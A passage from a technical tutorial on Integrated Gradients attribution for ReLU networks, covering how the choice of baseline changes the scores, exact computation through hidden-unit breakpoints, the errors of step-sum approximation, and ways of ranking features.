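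Depending on the baseline, x₁ ranks first, ranks second or gets a score of zero. Each row is correct for its own baseline. The first row divides up the difference between an output of 3.5 and an output of 0, most of which is due to x₁. The second compares the input with a case where x₁ is already 1.5, so half of the effect of x₁ is present in both cases and cancels out. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) doesn't change the scores, because the first unit is off at both points and everywhere between them.

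Every score contains the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, however steeply the output depends on it. In the last row, x₁ scores zero even though the slope in x₁ is 2 along the entire path, twice the slope in x₂.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zeros baseline, a blood sugar of 0 would score 0, although it would be fatal. In images, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of 0 even if the object is black. Tables with yes/no features have the same problem. If the baseline for "owns a home" is 0, an applicant who doesn't own one always gets a score of 0 for that feature, whatever the network has learned about it.

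### Does a near-zero output identify the right baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) advised choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. If the output at the baseline is zero, one can read the scores as dividing all of F(x) among the features. Cui and Fan (2026) restate and dispute both recommendations in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*.

However, many baselines can have an output of exactly zero and still give different rankings. Consider F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1:

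- From (0, 0), the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 halfway along the path. The unit is on for the second half, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.5.
- From (1, 0), only x₂ changes. The unit switches on as soon as x₂ starts to rise, and the scores are 0 and 1.
- From (0, 1), only x₁ changes, and the scores are 1 and 0.

The output is zero at all three baselines. In fact, it is zero at any baseline (a, b) with a + b ≤ 1. The unit is then on for a share 1/(2 − a − b) of the path, and the scores are

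IG₁ = (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) and IG₂ = (1 − b)/(2 − a − b)

We can divide the output between the two features in any way by choosing a and b. The baseline (2, −1) even gives them scores of −1 and 2. A baseline with zero output makes the sum of the scores easy to read, but it doesn't determine how that sum is divided.

The advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero also depends on the choice of output. For a yes/no classifier, a probability near zero is a strong prediction of "no", while a logit near zero corresponds to a probability near 0.5. If the output is an insurance premium or a house price, there may be no realistic input with an output near zero.

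Cui and Fan object on similar grounds, using image models. They argue that the advice seemed to work in 2017 because the softmax pushes the probabilities of most classes close to zero. In object detection, the network also outputs the coordinates of a box around each object, and a black image still produces boxes with non-zero coordinates. They conclude that users should choose the baseline from the input alone, and that any input will do if users read the scores as explaining a difference between two outputs. They are right about what the scores mean, but this gives little help in choosing a baseline. Their proposed measure of quality, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, doesn't help either, because exact scores have a gap of zero for every baseline.

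### Single baselines for tabular data

An all-zero baseline suits features for which zero means that something is absent, such as the number of times a word occurs in an email. It doesn't suit categories coded as 0, 1, 2 and 3, because zero is one of the categories (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*). It also doesn't suit physical quantities that can never be zero, or rotation angles, for which zero is a particular direction (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024, *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*). In the loan network, the all-zero baseline is a newborn with no income, whose approval score is 3, while the applicant's is 2. The feature scores against this baseline therefore explain why the applicant does one point worse than the newborn.

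The mean of the training data is another common baseline. Many people standardise their features before training by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean is then zero, so a zero baseline compares the input with an average case. This works well for explaining what is unusual about a case, but it has two weaknesses. The average case may be unlike any real one. For example, if 30 per cent of applicants own a home, the mean applicant owns 0.3 of a home. Also, a feature with an average value always scores zero, even if that value is what makes the case safe.

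The baseline can also be the mean of a subgroup. Popoola and Sheppard average the feature values of people who belong to the same protected group and have the same true outcome. Scores against this baseline show which features distinguish a person from a typical member of that group with that outcome, and this precise comparison is useful for ranking features. They also compute the same person's scores against the baselines of both groups, scale each set of scores to the same length, measure how far apart the two sets are, and penalise the network for large differences during training.

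A neutral baseline is an input that gives a logit of zero or equal probabilities for all classes. The scores then show which features moved the output away from neutral. This suits questions about a decision, but there are usually many neutral inputs, and the choice among them can change the scores. Suppose the loan network approves anyone with a positive weighted sum, and treat that sum as the logit. The applicant aged 30 with an income of 50 has a logit of 2. Someone of the same age with an income of 48 has a logit of 0, and against this baseline the scores are 0 for age and 2 for income. Someone with an income of 50 but aged about 31.2 also has a logit of 0, and against that baseline the scores are 2 for age and 0 for income.

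Picking the neutral point closest to the applicant removes the ambiguity, but which point is closest depends on the units. With age in years and income in thousands of dollars, the closest neutral point gives age an attribution of 1.49 and income 0.51. With income in tens of thousands, it gives age 0.06 and income 1.94. The features need to be on a common scale, such as standard deviations, for the distance to be meaningful.

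Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, tested a neutral baseline, the input at which the class probabilities are most evenly spread. Tan created small tables in which some features jointly determined the label and the others were irrelevant, and trained a two-layer network on them to 100 per cent accuracy. He then set all the features of the baseline to one common value, tried every such value in the valid range, and compared each set of scores with the correct answer. The values with the smallest error were very close to those that made the class probabilities most even. The zero and random baselines gave clearly larger errors.

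This is encouraging for small networks, but the search covered only baselines with the same value for every feature, so it avoided the problem of having many neutral points. Tan's follow-up on handwritten digit images is weaker evidence, because he had no correct attributions to compare against and used a vote among several attribution methods instead.

A contrasting case is a baseline that differs from the input in a way the user wants explained. In the first calculation with the loan network, it was the applicant ten years earlier. Other examples are another applicant who was accepted and the same patient without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues for using a healthy version of the patient as the baseline in medical models. If this version differs from the patient only in the features that the disease affects, all the other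 features score zero, because each score is multiplied by the feature's difference from the baseline. The paper also derives a bound on the error in the scores when the healthy version is only approximate, and the bound tightens as the approximation improves.

A ReLU network can break this kind of stability. For max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change in output to x₁ with the baseline (0.01, 0), and to x₂ with the baseline (0, 0.01). The quality of the baseline also matters, because if a model generated the healthy version and changed a feature unrelated to the disease, that feature can receive a score.

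### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, we can draw baselines x' from a distribution D, usually the training data, and average the scores. This is called expected gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues give the formula, which they credit to Erion and colleagues:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ ]

E averages over baselines x' drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, one draws k baselines, picks one random position on the path from each, and averages the k products. If the network and training set are small, one can avoid random draws by computing Integrated Gradients scores with each training row as the baseline and averaging them.

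By completeness, the averaged scores add up to

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x')]

The scores now account for the difference between the output and the average output over D, E[F(x')]. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the same property for averages with unequal weights, with the weighted average output replacing E[F(x')].

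Averaging the scores over several baselines can give a different result from scoring against the average baseline. If the three baselines from the table above, (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0), are the whole dataset, expected gradients averages the x₁ scores of 2, 1 and 0 to get 1, and gives x₂ a score of 1.5. The sum is 2.5, which is the output of 3.5 minus the average baseline output of 1. The mean of the three baselines is about (1.17, 0), where the output is only 0.33. Against this single baseline, x₁ scores 1.67 and x₂ scores 1.5, so x₁ now ranks above x₂. The two procedures agree in a linear model, so any difference between them comes from units that switch on or off.

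The average also helps with the blood sugar problem. Suppose x is how far a patient's blood sugar is above or below normal, and the risk is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so both high and low levels are dangerous. Half of the patients in the data are at +1 and half are at −1. The mean baseline is then 0, so for a patient at 0, blood sugar gets a score of 0. Expected gradients gives it a score of −1, because this patient's risk is 1 below the average.

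Expected gradients suits questions about how a case compares with a population, but the user still has to pick the population. Comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants answers a different question from comparing the same applicant with accepted ones. Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), averaging over the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each feature 0.5, although the first baseline alone gives all the attribution to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁. The path from a data point to the input may also pass through unrealistic cases, even if both ends are real.

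Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more gradient evaluations than a single baseline to reach the same accuracy. *FRInGe* (2026) describes another way to choose the set of baselines, Shapley Integrated Gradients, which samples them so that the scores come closer to Shapley values.

### What comparisons of baselines have found

Haug and colleagues ran the comparison most relevant to small ReLU networks. They used five tabular datasets on human activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending, with 11 to 561 features each. For Integrated Gradients, they trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a sigmoid output. They chose a shallow network because deeper ones tend to dampen noise in the input. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification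 error. A larger drop means that the network relied more on those features.

Averaged over the datasets, four baselines gave competitive results:

- a constant value,
- a sample of training data,
- the input plus Gaussian noise,
- a blurred input, in which each feature is smoothed with its neighbours (they averaged over 1,000 random column orders, since columns in a table have no natural neighbours).

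Two other baselines, one that drew each feature uniformly from its valid range and one that used the case furthest from the input, did worse and often struggled to beat a random baseline. No baseline was best everywhere, and on the fraud data they all did equally well.

Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the distribution of the data. This fits the poor results of the two extreme baselines, which can produce cases unlike any in the data. It is less convincing for the Gaussian baseline, which is centred on the input. The noise falls above and below the input equally often, so in a linear model the average score of every feature tends to zero as the number of draws grows. The constant baseline did well, but the continuous features had been standardised, so the usual constant, zero, was the mean of each of them, and the result is not evidence for using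 zero on raw data.

The results for images differ. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, a large image classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either the mean or a blurred version of the image and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data and baselines of uniform random noise beat most of the others. Uniform noise was one of the two poor choices in the tabular study, so a baseline that works on images may not work on tables.

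The blurred baseline did as well as the best ones when the test also removed pixels by blurring. This suggests that a baseline's score in such tests depends partly on how closely it resembles the replacement values. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline.

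Bardhan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate simulated collisions containing a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary background collisions, and wanted to know what distinguishes the two. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units with Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. They compared an all-zero baseline with an average over 200 background collisions, about 20 from each of ten physical processes. For each baseline, they ranked the features by their average scores over 5,000 collisions with the heavy quark, then retrained the network on only the top k features.

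The rankings from background collisions gave higher accuracy than the ranking from zero until k reached about 15. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. Weighting the background processes by how often they occur in the collider helped slightly. All the baselines put the same feature first, a sum of momenta that is much larger in collisions with the new quark. The zero baseline and the unweighted background baseline also ranked the masses of some particle jets in the top five, though these masses barely separate the two kinds of collision. Only the weighted background baseline ranked them much lower.

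This is good evidence for using a contrasting population as the baseline when choosing features for a new network. It is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because a retrained network can get the same information from a different, correlated feature. Bardhan and colleagues also removed features from the trained network without retraining it, but found no clear pattern, mostly because many features overlapped.

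More recent work by Tran and colleagues tries to choose among image baselines automatically. They start with six: black, white, two colours taken from the image, and two of random noise. For each baseline, they rank the pixels and count how many of the top ones they must mask to reduce the output to a set fraction of its original value. Baselines that need fewer masked pixels get more weight. On seven image classifiers, this lowered the score on a deletion test, where lower is better, by 19 to 36 per cent compared with equal weights (from 0.057 to 0.037 on ResNet101, for example). A measure of overlap with the relevant part of the image improved by 6 to 19 per cent. The deletion result is partly to be expected, since the weights already favour baselines that do well when pixels are masked. The overlap measure avoids this problem, but it is a fair test only if the network uses the part of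 the image that people consider relevant.

The same weighting would be easy to compute on a small tabular network. It would give more weight to baselines whose attributions identify the features that lower the output fastest when masked. That is a different aim from comparing an applicant with accepted applicants, and reweighting the baselines would change any such comparison the user had in mind.

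## Computing the scores exactly in a ReLU network

Once the output and baseline are chosen, the only hard part of the formula is the integral. For a ReLU network, the integral is a finite sum. With one hidden layer, computing it requires only the weights and each hidden unit's weighted sum at the baseline and at the input.

### One hidden layer

Take the network F(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and let wⱼᵢ be the weight of unit j on feature i. While unit j is on, it adds vⱼwⱼᵢ to the slope of F in feature i, and while it is off, it adds nothing. Its contribution to the average slope is therefore vⱼwⱼᵢ times the fraction of the path on which it is on. This fraction is the unit's active share, pⱼ. Multiplying the average slope by the change in the feature gives the score:

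IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ pⱼ

To find pⱼ, compute the unit's weighted sum at the baseline, z'ⱼ = wⱼ·x' + bⱼ, and at the input, zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Between the two ends the weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once:

- If it is positive at both ends, pⱼ = 1.
- If it is negative at both ends, pⱼ = 0.
- If it rises from negative to positive, pⱼ = zⱼ/(zⱼ − z'ⱼ).
- If it falls from positive to negative, pⱼ = z'ⱼ/(z'ⱼ − zⱼ).

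Whenever zⱼ and z'ⱼ differ, one expression covers all four cases and also those where one end is exactly zero:

pⱼ = [ReLU(zⱼ) − ReLU(z'ⱼ)] / (zⱼ − z'ⱼ)

If both weighted sums are zero, the path runs along the unit's kink and the active share has no value.

As an example, take this network with three hidden units, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1):

F(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 2 ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

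The first unit's weighted sum rises from −1 to 2, so the unit is on for 2/3 of the path. The second falls from 1 to −1, which gives an active share of 1/2. The third rises from 0 to 1, so that unit is on the whole way. The scores are

IG₁ = 2 × (3 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1) = 4

IG₂ = 1 × (3 × 2/3 + 0 − 1 × 1) = 1

They add up to 5, and the output rises from 2 to 7.

The formula requires a linear output, so for a yes/no classifier it gives the scores for the logit. A sigmoid on top acts as another nonlinear layer.

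### Splitting the scores by hidden unit

Each term of the sum is the part of a feature's score that passes through one hidden unit.

| Hidden unit | Active share | Part of x₁'s score | Part of x₂'s score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 ReLU(1 − x₁) | 1/2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The feature x₂ has a low score because it raises the output by 2 through the first unit but lowers it by 1 through the third.

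The totals in the last column are the units' conductances, a measure that Lundstrom and colleagues attribute to Dhamdhere and colleagues (2018). With one hidden layer, a unit's conductance is the change in what it adds to the output. This follows from summing the unit's row over all features. The products wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) sum to zⱼ − z'ⱼ, which cancels the denominator of pⱼ and leaves vⱼ[ReLU(zⱼ) − ReLU(z'ⱼ)]. Adding these changes over all units gives F(x) − F(x'), which proves completeness again, without calculus.

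In a deeper network, the effect of a hidden unit on the output can change along the path, so the unit's values at the two ends no longer determine its conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues integrate the slope of the output with respect to the unit times the slope of the unit with respect to the feature. To test whether conductance identifies important units, they ranked the units of the image classifier ResNet-152 by average conductance and set them to zero one after another. In a convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy, while zeroing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, perhaps because importance is spread evenly across that layer in a classifier with 1,000 classes.

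### Where other methods give the same scores

The expression for pⱼ divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its weighted sum. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the same ratio, so it also gives 4 and 1 in the example. The two methods give the same scores on every network with one hidden layer and a linear output, provided they use the same baseline and no path runs along a kink.

This agreement also holds for any differentiable activation, because the single-unit formula in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* contains the same ratio. By linearity, the formula carries over to a layer of such units. In the paper's logistic regression experiments on tabular mushroom and spam email data, Integrated Gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT produced attributions with nearly identical average sparseness.

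Gradient times input usually gives something else. At (2, 1) the first and third units are on, so the slopes are 4 and 2 and the scores are 8 and 2, twice the correct total. The biases cause the whole discrepancy. Without them the network would be

3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

All three weighted sums are now zero at the baseline and change in proportion to α, so each unit stays either on or off along the whole path after the baseline. Every active share is therefore 1 or 0, and the average slope equals the slope at the input. Integrated Gradients also gives 8 and 2, which now sum to the correct change because the new network's output rises from 0 to 10.

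The same holds for bias-free ReLU networks of any depth, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every unit's output by that number. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Hesse and colleagues (2021) with proving that such networks need only one forward and one backward pass. It adds that the shortcut doesn't extend to other baselines or to networks with biases.

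Shapley values are also 4 and 1 in the original example, but only because the differences between the two methods on individual units happen to cancel. For the first unit, the Shapley values are 4.5 and 1.5, while Integrated Gradients gives 4 and 2. For the third unit, the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, while Integrated Gradients gives 2 and −1.

### Deeper networks

A unit in the second hidden layer receives signals from units that switch along the path, so its weighted sum can cross zero several times. Its values at the two ends are no longer enough to tell when it is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this in 2019 with an algorithm named ExactLine, which finds every breakpoint on the path, one layer at a time:

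1. Compute the weighted sums of the first-layer units at the baseline and at the input. For each unit whose sum changes sign, the breakpoint is at α = −z'/(z − z').
2. Sort these breakpoints. They divide the path into segments on which no first-layer unit switches, so the second layer's weighted sums change at a constant rate within each segment.
3. Compute the second-layer sums at the ends of every segment, and add a breakpoint wherever one of them crosses zero inside a segment.
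4. Repeat for the remaining layers.
5. In each final segment, compute the gradient at the midpoint and multiply each slope by the change in its feature over that segment. Adding up the products for a feature gives its exact score.

For an example with two hidden layers, feed the first two units of F into another ReLU, and keep the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1):

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁) − 0.5)

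The first-layer breakpoints are α = 1/3 and α = 1/2. At α = 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, the outer unit's weighted sum is 0.5, −0.17, 0 and 1.5. The sum crosses zero at α = 1/4, within the first segment, and again at α = 1/2. The outer unit is off between these two points, which is a quarter of the path, and on for the rest.

| Part of the path | Slopes in x₁, x₂ | Changes in x₁, x₂ | Added to x₁'s score | Added to x₂'s score |
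|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | −1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores sum to 1, which matches the output's rise from 0.5 to 1.5. DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints. Between them, the outer unit's weighted sum and output both rise by 1, so DeepLIFT treats the unit as if it had been on throughout. It scores x₁ at 0.33 and x₂ at 0.67, ranking x₂ first, while Integrated Gradients scores them equally.

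It would be a mistake to look for breakpoints in the output instead of in the units. Consider

H(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output of H is zero everywhere, so it has no bend. Yet both hidden units switch on halfway, where the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The exact scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the gradient is constant on every segment if the breakpoints are where the hidden units' weighted sums change sign.

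The number of segments determines how much computation is needed. One hidden layer with m units has at most m + 1 segments. Two hidden layers of 16 units each have at most 17 × 17 = 289, since each of the 17 first-layer segments can split into 17 again. With l layers of d units, the bound grows like dˡ, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units never switch between active and inactive along a given path. Their program took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, and they recommend exact scores wherever the computation is feasible. A later tool, *SyReNN* (2021), computes exact scores in the same way, as a weighted sum of finitely many gradients.

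Integrated Gradients takes little compute because it needs only the linear pieces of the network that its straight-line path crosses. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* instead represents a deep ReLU network by its linear pieces over the whole input space, and the number of those pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

ExactLine also handles max-pooling and batch normalisation, but not operations that are curved between breakpoints. If the only such operation is a final sigmoid, the scores can still be computed exactly. The logit is linear within each segment, so the formula for a single unit from *Concise Explanations* applies, and each feature's share of the change in probability is proportional to its slope in the logit times the change in that feature. The earlier calculation for 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂), where the probability reversed the ranking, applied this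 formula to each half of the path.

### The usual sum over steps

Most software doesn't look for breakpoints. It follows the approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues gave in 2017, which computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

This is a right-hand sum, because each step uses the slope at its right end. For F with m = 5, the points are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1:

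| α | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The estimated scores are 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4. They add up to 6.6, but the output rises by only 5.

The error comes entirely from the active shares. The first unit is on at four of the five points, so the sum uses 4/5 instead of 2/3. The second is on at two, so the sum uses 2/5 instead of 1/2. A right-hand sum gives too much weight to units that switch on along the path and too little to units that switch off. In this network both errors raise the score of x₁, the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.4.

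For one hidden layer this also gives a guarantee. The estimated active share of a unit that switches is off by at most 1/m, and units that never switch cause no error as long as they don't start or end exactly at zero. The error in the score of feature i is therefore at most

(|xᵢ − x'ᵢ|/m) × Σⱼ |vⱼwⱼᵢ|, summed over the units that switch

For x₁ the bound is 2 × (3 + 2)/m = 10/m, which guarantees an error below 0.05 only with more than 200 steps, while the exact calculation needs three gradients.

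The trapezoidal and midpoint rules both halve the worst-case error in an active share, to 1/(2m). The trapezoidal rule averages the right-hand sum with the left-hand sum, which uses the slope at the left end of each step. The midpoint rule uses the slope halfway along each step, so it needs just one gradient per step. With six steps, the midpoint rule gives exactly 4 and 1 for F, because the breakpoints at 1/3 and 1/2 happen to fall on boundaries between steps. Seven steps would not give exact scores.

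Sotoudeh and Thakur compared three of these rules on three networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They counted how many gradients each rule needed to come within 5 per cent of the exact scores and remain within 5 per cent with up to five more gradients.

| Network | Exact | Left-hand | Right-hand | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
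| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages are somewhat low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 gradients. The trapezoidal rule needed the fewest gradients on average, though on some images in every network it was less accurate than the other two. For image networks of this size, sampling takes far less computation than the exact method. The exact method takes less on a tabular network with one hidden layer of 50 units, where it needs at most 51 gradients, or none with the closed form.

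Code that follows a published formula can also give wrong scores. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives a formula that sums over m + 1 points, from k = 0 to m, but divides by m. On a linear model, this multiplies every score by (m + 1)/m, which makes it 20 per cent too large for m = 5.

### What the completeness check misses

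Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the sum of the estimated scores with the change in output, and to increase the number of steps, m, if the two don't match. The usual 20 to 300 steps are meant to bring the two within 5 per cent of each other, though the team used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. The check detects the error for F with five steps, because the estimated scores sum to 6.6 while the output changes by 5.

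Checking that the scores sum to the change in output does not catch the error for H. With m = 3, the points are α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and both units are on at two of the three. The estimated scores are 0.67 and −0.67 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, an error of a third, but they still sum to zero, which is the change in output. For this function the gap is zero for every m, so even a single step, with scores of 1 and −1, would pass the check.

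Using too few steps can also make the ranking wrong. If we add a linear term 0.6x₃ and move x₃ from 0 to 1, its score is 0.6 at any number of steps. Ranked by absolute value, x₃ comes first under the exact scores, since the other two features score 0.5 and −0.5. With three steps they score 0.67 and −0.67, so x₃ comes last, even though the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output is still zero.

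Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the error of the summed integral, so it is the sum of the features' signed errors. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, conclude that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, because positive and negative errors offset each other. A large gap therefore means that the scores are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the gap is small.

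The CIFAR10 experiment suggests that this matters in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur first chose the number of steps as the 2017 paper recommends, large enough for the scores to add up approximately to the change in output. The errors of 25 to 45 per cent mentioned earlier come from these estimates, with the largest error on the largest network. The three networks have thousands of breakpoints on a typical path and 3,072 input values per image, so errors have far more room to cancel than in a table with ten columns. The percentages should not be applied to small networks, but the check has the same flaw there.

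When exact scores are out of reach, a better test is to track how the individual scores change as m grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for contributions that pass through particular routes in a network, using 1,012 validation images of the digit 3 and taking the values at 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the errors of individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution, and the lists of top contributions overlapped with the reference by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images. The total was already within 1 per cent at the lowest step counts, so it alone would have given little indication of when to stop. For a ranking, the overlap of the top features is the most direct check.

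### Placing the steps better

Several later methods still sample the path but choose the points more carefully. Bhat and Raychowdhury divide the path into a few equal intervals, measure how much the class probability changes in each, and give more steps to intervals with larger changes. The probability often rises early and then stays nearly flat; in one of their images, it was 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.89 at the end. On the image classifier InceptionV3, their method reached the same completeness gap 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing. Using more than eight intervals gave worse results because some intervals then received almost no steps.

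However, both the method and its evaluation rely on the output, which never changes for H. Nothing would direct the method to place steps near the breakpoint, and the completeness gap would not reveal the mistake.

Swain and Singhi instead estimate how fast the gradients change along the path for 200 images, then choose one set of points that minimises a bound on the average error and use it for every image. On InceptionV3, the average gap as a fraction of the output change fell from 0.708 to 0.404 with 16 points and from 0.166 to 0.123 with 64. With 128 points the improvement was negligible, from 0.066 to 0.065. A shared set of points makes sense for photographs that all brighten from black, and the patterns were similar from image to image. In a small tabular network, though, the breakpoints can be in quite different places for different rows.

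*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes adaptive sampling for a variant of Integrated Gradients and reports that it has only a minor effect on the ordinary method. None of these results includes a comparison with exact scores, so it remains unclear how much adaptive sampling helps. Some users take many points instead. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

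Another approach is to change the network so that the integral is easier to approximate. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with softplus and shows that the sum needs fewer points to converge as the corner becomes rounder. The scores are then for the smoothed network, so more rounding reduces the numerical error but takes the function further from the original.

Feng and colleagues design a network for graphs that computes only polynomials. Its activation is z + θz², with θ learned in training. Four such layers give an output of degree at most 16, so each slope has degree at most 15 along the path. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule with unevenly spaced and weighted points, integrates such a polynomial exactly with eight points. On five datasets, the network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard network's. The guarantee doesn't hold for ReLU networks, because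 their slopes jump and no fixed set of points can be exact for a jump that may occur anywhere.

For ReLU networks, the corresponding method is to find where the network is linear and use one point there. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) does this for integrals over whole regions of inputs. Its program checks whether a box of inputs lies inside a single linear piece. If it does, a simple rule integrates the network over that box exactly. ExactLine computes exact integrals along a straight path, using one gradient per linear segment.

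## Turning the scores into a ranking of features

Integrated Gradients scores the input features for one prediction at a time, so it gives a local ranking directly. A global ranking, for a whole dataset, also needs a rule for combining scores across predictions, and different rules can put the same features in opposite orders.

### Ranking the features of one prediction

For a local ranking:

1. Compute the scores for the chosen output and baseline, exactly if possible.
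2. Add up the scores of any columns that belong to the same feature.
3. Sort the features by absolute value and print each score with its sign.

Suppose income scores +3, debt −4 and age +0.5. Sorting by absolute value gives debt, income, age. Sorting by signed value puts debt last, although debt moved the output most. The signed order is useful for narrower questions, such as which features counted most against an applicant.

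Some users convert the scores to shares of the total:

rᵢ = |IGᵢ| / Σₖ |IGₖ|

*AGOP-IxG* uses this formula, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every score is zero. Converting scores to shares does not change a local ranking, but shares are easy to misread. Debt has 4/7.5, or 53 per cent, of the sum of the absolute scores, but it does not account for 53 per cent of the change in output, which is only −0.5.

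### Ranking the features of a dataset

For a global ranking, the usual procedure is:

1. Choose the rows that the ranking should describe, such as all held-out applicants or only the rejected ones.
2. Score every row with the same output and the same baseline, or the same set of baselines.
3. Within each row, add up the scores of columns that belong to the same feature.
4. Take absolute values, then average them over the rows.
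5. Sort the features by this average.

Taking the average before the absolute values can reverse the ranking. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.5|x₂| = 2 ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(−x₁) + 0.5 ReLU(x₂) + 0.5 ReLU(−x₂)

with the baseline (0, 0) and a dataset of four points.

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
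| (−1, −1) | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Mean signed score | | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute score | | 2 | 0.5 |

x₁ ranks first by absolute value in all four rows. Ranking by mean signed score puts x₂ first, and x₁'s mean is zero because its positive and negative scores cancel.

The mean signed scores measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the average output and the baseline output, which is rarely what people want to know. By completeness, the scores add up to that difference, which here is 0.5, and x₂ accounts for all of it. But in a linear model with the mean of the data as its baseline, every feature has a mean signed score of exactly zero, since the deviations from the mean cancel. The same happens in any network if every row serves once as input against every row as baseline, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of each score.

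Plotting each row's score against the feature's value shows the direction of the feature's effect, which mean absolute scores leave out. In the example, the score of x₁ rises from −2 to 2 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, while the score of x₂ is 0.5 at both of its values.

### Mean, median or share

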